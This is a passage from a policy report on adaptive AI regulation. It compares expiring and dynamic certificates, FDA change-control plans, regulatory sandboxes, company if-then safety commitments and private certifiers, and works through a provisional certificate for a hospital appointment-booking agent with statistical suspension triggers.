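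For emergencies, Conner recommends a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible override by Congress. Under this proposal, the government could have acted just as quickly on 12 June, but it would have had to state the danger. Anthropic could also have asked a judge why eight other models that produced the same exploit were still available.

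## Can a certificate change as knowledge grows?

A temporary restriction, like the one Conner proposes, gives officials time to learn more about a model that worries them. Temporary permission can do the same. An authority approves what current evidence supports, then widens, narrows or ends the approval as it learns more. Several designs work this way, and they differ mainly in what the authority decides at the start.

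| Design | Fixed in advance | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic certification | The stages of testing | The uses and settings that the permission covers |
| Expiring certificate | The scope, the minimum scores and the end date | Whether the permission continues |
| Pre-agreed change plan | Which updates the maker may release, and how it must test them | The product, within those limits |
| Regulatory sandbox | The length and conditions of a supervised trial | The rules that apply after the trial |
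| If-then commitment | The ability that makes a safeguard necessary | The safeguards in force and, if the company wrote the rule, the rule |
| Private certifier | The outcome that the state wants | The tests that the certifier uses |

### Widening permission one setting at a time

Under dynamic certification, an authority approves a system for a particular use in a particular setting, and each further use or setting needs its own evidence. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that may at first fly only over the countryside in daylight. If it performs well, the authority can allow flights over towns or at night. It can withdraw either permission if performance drops or a new risk appears.

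They describe three stages of testing for a robot that delivers parcels in a city. In the first, designers write a precise model of what the robot should do in each situation and run simulated robots in a virtual city. This exposes conflicting requirements, such as delivering on time and moving slowly in a crowd, before anyone has paid to build the robot. The second stage takes place on purpose-built streets or in a secluded part of a real city, where testers set up situations in which the robot is likely to fail. In the third, the robot works on ordinary streets under close monitoring, and the designers use what they learn to correct the model from the first stage.

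Most AI releases have nothing like the second stage. For the medical assistant, such a stage might mean paying families to use it in ways its makers did not intend, including on each other's phones. This testing could well have exposed the paracetamol fault before any child was at risk.

The amount of testing grows quickly, since four uses in five settings already make 20 combinations, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses.

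Bakirtzis and colleagues also warn that regulators lack the tools they would need to measure how uncertain a system's behaviour is, to know what a good result in a simulation means for a real street, and to check whether the system respects the values people expect of it. Without them, dynamic certification could become "a mere regulatory checklist" that repeats today's habit of deploying and monitoring. An authority might, for example, widen a permission every six months on schedule rather than on evidence. Bakirtzis and colleagues accept that early rules may fail to prevent catastrophic losses and that regulators would have to learn from the investigations. The method therefore suits delivery robots much better than models that could help someone start a pandemic.

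### Permission that runs out

CDEI found that in other industries, the more detail a certificate contains, the shorter its life tends to be. A certificate that gives the error rate of a particular AI model may be wrong after the model's next update.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate that covers one model used for one purpose, with specified data, powers, human checks and shutdown controls. The certificate has an end date, and a hospital's computers, for example, could check every day whether it is still valid, much as a browser checks a website's security certificate. The authority can suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, if the evidence turns out to be wrong, or if the system's behaviour or the data it handles drift outside what the tests covered.

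The decision depends on five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with the intended purpose, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of the records. Every score must reach the minimum, so a company cannot make up for a missing off switch with excellent accuracy. If the minimum is 75, a system that scores 90, 88, 85, 92 and 60 fails, although its average is 83. Where lives are at stake, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also reach the minimum.

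Saparning defines the risk score as expected harm but approves only high scores, so the formula, read literally, would favour dangerous systems and needs correcting before anyone could use it. A larger problem is that the scheme treats making evidence hard to alter as protection against fraud. It stores a digital fingerprint of every file, which would expose a company that edited a bad test result afterwards but not one that ran a dishonest test in the first place. The proposal is a blueprint by one author, who has not tried it on a real system.

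Saparning expects insurers to do most of the enforcing by refusing to cover any system without a valid certificate. Insurers are currently refusing coverage for other reasons, and an insurer that won't cover AI at all gives a company no reason to get certified. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes these refusals to a lack of data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are, and recommends a federal incident database to supply that data.

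### Updates approved in advance

If every update ended a certificate, companies would put off repairs. The FDA deals with this by approving some future updates together with the product. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how makers of AI-enabled medical devices can apply. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes the changes it plans, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. Other significant changes still need one, and Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the agency supplies a flowchart for deciding which changes do.

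The maker of the medical assistant might plan to add new medicines every three months. Its plan could require the assistant to answer 3,000 test questions about each new medicine without giving a dangerous answer, and to remain as accurate as before on the old ones. By the 3/n rule, passing that test would put the rate of dangerous answers about the new medicine below one in 1,000. To offer the assistant to children, the maker would have to apply again, because that would change whom the device is for.

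The law behind these plans also guards against the long chains of small changes that can weaken the 510(k) procedure. A rival may compare its device only with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one the maker has since updated under a plan.

A plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, and nobody foresaw having to switch off the assistant's memory. The simplest remedy is for the authority to also give makers advance approval to disable a feature, restore an earlier version or add a warning. A maker could then act on the day it finds a fault and tell the authority afterwards.

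### What sandboxes have taught regulators

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator made the idea popular in 2016. In the best-known result, economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms in the British sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital over the next two years than similar firms outside it. Investors evidently valued the regulator's attention, but we cannot tell from this figure whether the regulator learned anything.

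Better evidence on that point comes from Norway, where the data protection authority used a sandbox to examine a program that would predict how long people would stay on sick leave. The authority concluded that the welfare agency probably had a legal basis for using such a program, but doubted that the law let the agency train one on people's past records. It found this gap in the law before the program affected anyone.

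Utah's AI office studied mental health chatbots with their developers, and the work led to a 2025 law that requires the chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' data. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for common medicines. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works without them. Even if all 250 are right, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, so the later monitoring matters more than the initial check.

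Connecticut is planning a sandbox too, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. A state will probably learn more from a sandbox about unclear laws than about rare harms, because the trials are small and the companies in them volunteer and know a regulator is watching.

### If a model can do this, it needs that safeguard

Some AI companies have set rules for themselves, usually called if-then commitments, that require specific safeguards if a model has a specific capability. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards for a model with that ability, so the company added filters against dangerous requests and tightened security for the model's weights.

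This format suits the evidence dilemma well because nobody has to predict when an ability will arrive. But eight days before Anthropic announced the stronger safeguards, it made them easier to achieve by dropping the requirement that its security withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to the systems that process the weights.

Other companies also changed their rules. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its Preparedness Framework tracks. It also said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would announce the change publicly. Google DeepMind mostly extended its framework, adding harmful manipulation in September 2025 and reviewing some large internal uses of its models as well as public releases.

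The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The new policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that pausing while its competitors continued would not make anyone safer.

That argument may be right, but it applies exactly when keeping the promise would be expensive. A company may drop a safeguard because experience showed it was useless or because it was inconvenient, and outsiders often can't tell which from the revised document. California's SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and to publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. They can still weaken the framework if they explain why. A stricter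 law could let companies strengthen their rules at any time but require an authority's consent to weaken them.

### Private certifiers under public supervision

A public agency may lack the staff to keep revising its tests. In Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action*, the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that states license private bodies to do this work. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards and audit its certified developers every year. Developers that chose to join would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits over harm) unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) limits the protection to harm that customers cause by misusing a model.

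Ball uses a hypothetical scandal to show how revocation would work. A certifier quietly lets one developer skip an expensive defence against a well-known attack, and thieves then steal the data of hundreds of millions of users. State attorneys general investigate, and the certifier loses its licence. Every developer it certified then loses the protection that came with certification. The developer that skipped the defence may struggle to find another certifier, though the others can. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers known for leniency.

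The weakness is that revoking a certifier's licence penalises so many companies. If five of the six largest developers used the same certifier, all five would be exposed to lawsuits. Ball accepts in the discussion on Hyperdimensional that this would be "a really expensive thing for a state to do" and that the harm would have to be quite bad to justify it. Certifiers might conclude that they could safely overlook smaller faults.

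Readers there also objected that the threat of lawsuits makes companies look for dangers that no standard lists. Ball replied that companies tend to ignore disasters large enough to bankrupt them. He also thinks liability can tempt a company to keep quiet about an unlikely danger so it can later claim in court that nobody could have foreseen it. Both points are plausible, but they are better arguments against relying on liability than for removing it. Ball suggests a compromise that keeps much of the incentive, in which a developer could become retroactively liable for any harm serious enough to get its certificate revoked.

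LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out the other difficulty, which is that developers would usually choose and pay their certifiers, as websites chose and paid TRUSTe. LawAI would require developers to buy liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. That is a much better incentive, but the proposal depends on finding insurers willing to sell the coverage.

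The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to get private certification. Each would have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether it manages catastrophic risk acceptably, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes this model, likes that the bill fixes no single testing method and lets the government revoke a verifier's licence. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the same flexibility. But *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists how much the bill leaves to one official, including the definition of a "substantial modification" to a model. An earlier draft also protected verifiers from lawsuits, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. This protection would have removed one of the few reasons for a certifier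 to be careful when its client wants a quick approval.

The Connecticut General Assembly passed a more cautious version, *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which lets the state approve up to five verifiers for a pilot that ends in March 2031. Each applicant must state which harms it will check for, what level of risk it considers acceptable and how it will measure that level. It must also have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change to the training data, the setting or the intended use. The state can remove a verifier if a model it passed causes the harm the verifier was checking for and this reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods.

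In Connecticut, a developer sued over an injury or damaged property can show its certificate to the court if the case concerns a risk that the certificate covers, but the certificate doesn't give it immunity. The developer can't use the certificate against the attorney general, or if the developer was reckless, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction. The pilot provisions take effect in October 2027, according to a bill summary from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), and the state must evaluate the programme by the end of 2028. That leaves only fifteen months to approve verifiers, have them certify models and see whether any of those models do harm.

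### A provisional certificate for a hospital

Suppose a company builds an AI agent that books and moves hospital appointments. Its worst foreseeable fault is booking an urgent patient after the doctor's deadline. The authority accepts one such delay in 1,000 urgent bookings and issues a provisional certificate.

The certificate limits the agent to 20,000 patients in ten hospitals, which should produce about 6,000 urgent bookings in six months. Every night, hospital staff compare these bookings with the doctors' deadlines, so they can find wrong delays without waiting for a patient to complain. The company must report each wrong delay within 72 hours, along with any other harm that patients suffer. The twelfth wrong delay within six months suspends the agent. The certificate expires after nine months unless the authority renews it, and each hospital must keep enough trained staff to take over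 the bookings.

If errors occur independently, the trigger of twelve works as follows.

| True rate of wrong delays | Expected in 6,000 bookings | Chance of suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 2 per cent |
| 2 in 1,000 | 12 | 54 per cent |
| 3 in 1,000 | 18 | 95 per cent |

The trigger will rarely suspend an acceptable agent by chance, and it will rarely miss one that is three times as dangerous as allowed. But an agent twice as dangerous as allowed has nearly an even chance of avoiding suspension. A lower trigger would catch such an agent more often but would also suspend more acceptable ones.

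In a good first six months, the agent makes three wrong delays in 6,000 urgent bookings, or one in 2,000. At 95 per cent confidence, its true rate could still be as high as 1.3 in 1,000, so the authority widens the certificate instead of making it permanent. The new certificate covers 80,000 patients in 40 hospitals for another nine months. If the agent keeps up the same rate, it will make about 12 wrong delays in the next 24,000 urgent bookings, which would put its true rate below about 0.8 in 1,000. The authority also has to raise the number of wrong delays that triggers suspension. If that number stayed at twelve, an agent with half the permitted error rate would have a 54 per cent chance of being suspended.

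In a bad first six months, the agent makes its twelfth wrong delay after four months and about 4,000 urgent bookings. The agent stops that day and staff take over. Investigators find that nine of the twelve errors happened in two hospitals where doctors type "urgent" into a notes field that the agent does not read. The company teaches the agent to read the field and tests the fix on old referrals.

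The other eight hospitals had three errors in about 3,200 bookings, which is just within the limit. The authority could let the agent restart there, but it should start a new count, because leaving out the worst results makes any system look better. The two remaining hospitals wait for the tests. If the company never finds the cause, the certificate runs out five months later and the company has to make its case again, so the authority does not have to prove that the agent is dangerous.

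### When the permission is hard to take back

Hospitals may want a five-year contract, and this company can promise them only nine months. Changing rules make it harder for companies to plan, borrow and hire, which is a serious problem for a small developer. An authority can help by publishing in advance what will lead it to widen, suspend or end a certificate. The scheduling company then knows the rules and is unsure only about its own product. Publishing these conditions doesn't help when someone discovers a new hazard, because the authority then has to change the test itself. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of speed limits, a regulator can gain by adjusting limits as evidence arrives, but companies still have to adapt to the changes.

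The expiry date also becomes less credible as the agent spreads. Suppose that after several renewals it runs in 400 hospitals, most of which have let their booking staff go despite the rule. Its error rate then rises to 3 in 1,000. If switching it off would delay 10 in 1,000 urgent appointments for lack of trained staff, suspension would hurt more patients than it protected. The authority would probably renew the certificate and ask for a repair, and the company would know this beforehand. The duty to keep trained staff is therefore as important as the trigger, and inspectors should test it, for instance by making each hospital work without the agent one day every few months.

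Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, even if the model's certificate expires. A hospital's certificate to use the model could still lapse, but that would not stop someone who had downloaded it to attack hospitals. An authority could at least ask the developer to offer the model as a service for several months before publishing the weights, so that people can find some of its faults while the developer can still switch it off.
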